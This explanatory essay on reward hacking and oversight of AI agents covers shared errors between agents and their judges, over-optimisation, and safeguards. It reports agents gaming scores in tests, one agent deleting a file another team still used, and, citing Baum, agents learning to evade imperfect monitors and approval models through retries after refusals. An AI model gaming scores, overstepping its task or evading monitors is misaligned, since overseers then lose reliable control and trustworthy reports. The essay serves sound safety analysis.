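Developers can also influence how readily an agent exploits a flawed score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a file that another team was still using. The tests use 25 scenarios, so a low rate doesn't rule out other kinds of shortcuts, but the size of the gap suggests that training makes a large difference.

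#### Labels that depend on the agent

Most people who receive spam have no reason to defend it, so their verdicts are a fairly independent check, apart from those of the fake accounts that voted "not spam". In RLHF, by contrast, people judge answers that training has optimised for the approval of people like them. Labellers who can't check an answer may reward whatever looks convincing. If a language model supplies the comparisons instead, its mistakes enter the reward model directly.

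#### Errors shared by agent and judge

A spam filter and a spammer have no common origin, but developers often build the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the agent, as Dou and colleagues note. The two models may then fail to recognise the same dangers.

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 dangerous situations, fails to recognise 100 of them, and proposes a bad action in each of those 100. The approval model recognises 90% of dangers overall. If its failures are independent of the agent's, it stops about 90 of the 100 bad actions. If it fails to recognise the same 100 situations, it stops none. On a test of bad actions written by people, the approval model would score about 90% in both cases, because those actions aren't limited to the dangers the agent misses.

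The size of the overlap in practice is uncertain. Wolf and colleagues built their agent and reward models from the same family of small models, Pythia, and did not compare this setup with one that mixed families. Using different families would not remove the problem entirely. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers were worst at stopping the commands that auto mode's classifier also missed, so some actions are probably hard for both people and models to judge. A team can estimate the overlap by collecting the agent's confirmed mistakes from audits and running two judges on them, one built on the agent's base model and one on another developer's. If the first judge misses many more of these mistakes but does as well as the second on test cases that people wrote, shared errors are the likely reason.

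Training an agent on a judge's verdicts can create shared errors even if the two models are otherwise unrelated. If the agent proposes 100 bad actions a week and the judge catches 83, training may remove all 83 and leave only the 17 that the judge misses. The judge's miss rate would then rise from 17% to 100%, although no more harm would get through than before. A team should therefore track missed bad actions as a share of all actions, because the miss rate alone would make successful training look like a failure.

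### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The best-supported measure is to collect new human comparisons from each new agent and keep the old ones that are still valid. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, this prevented the collapse of the first round but did not remove over-optimisation. Gains became small after the third round, so a team shouldn't expect a tenth round of the same procedure to solve the problems that remain after the first few.

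The evidence also supports limiting how far the agent moves from its starting point, because the worst failures came at high KL divergence. The first agent collapsed at 200 nats, but that is not a general limit, so a team has to find its own by having people judge the agent at several distances. It can then stop training before those judgments get worse, even if the reward is still rising.

That requires a judge whose verdicts play no part in training. In Dou and colleagues' work, the reward did not reveal the problem in the fourth round of dialogue training, but human judges and GPT-4 both found fewer wins. Even such a judge loses some of its independence if developers use it to choose between agents. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all truly win 70% of comparisons, and the judge compares 100 answers from each. The best-looking version will win about 78% by luck alone. Developers should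 measure the chosen version again on new prompts before trusting the result. If they choose this way many times, the agent will gradually fit the outside judge's mistakes too.

Audit labels need the same protection. Once an audit sample has been used for training, good results on it may mean only that the reward model has learned those cases. A team that checks 500 random actions a day could reserve half of them for measurement and release them for training after a few months, when newer audits have replaced them. Splitting the audits slows both measurement and training. With 250 audits a day for measurement instead of 500, detecting the doubling of misses takes 32 days. The team could instead use all 500 for measurement and train on cases that reach the review queue by other routes, but the training data would then leave out confident misses.

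The evidence is mixed on whether several reward models can offer independence at lower cost than people. Averaging them helped little at the smaller size and more at the larger. The models in that experiment shared a base model and a labeller, so they were unlikely to correct each other's mistakes. Judges with different base models and different inputs are more promising, but neither Wolf and colleagues nor Dou and colleagues tested that combination.

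Google's case supports keeping penalties away from any text a monitor relies on. Extending this to the monitor's verdicts is more of a judgement call. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when an imperfect monitor's penalties feed into the reward, more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor and so less safe. If a shortcut gains the agent 1 unit and detection loses it 5, taking the shortcut raises its expected reward wherever the chance of detection is below 20%. A monitor that catches 83% of bad actions on average can still fall below 20% in many situations, and training will tend to find them.

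A team can avoid this by using one approval model to train the agent and another to screen its actions, and by keeping the second model's refusals out of the training data, though this means losing useful examples. The team also has to check its logs, because records of past sessions often become training data for later agents, which can learn how to get past the approval model from a refusal followed by a successful retry.
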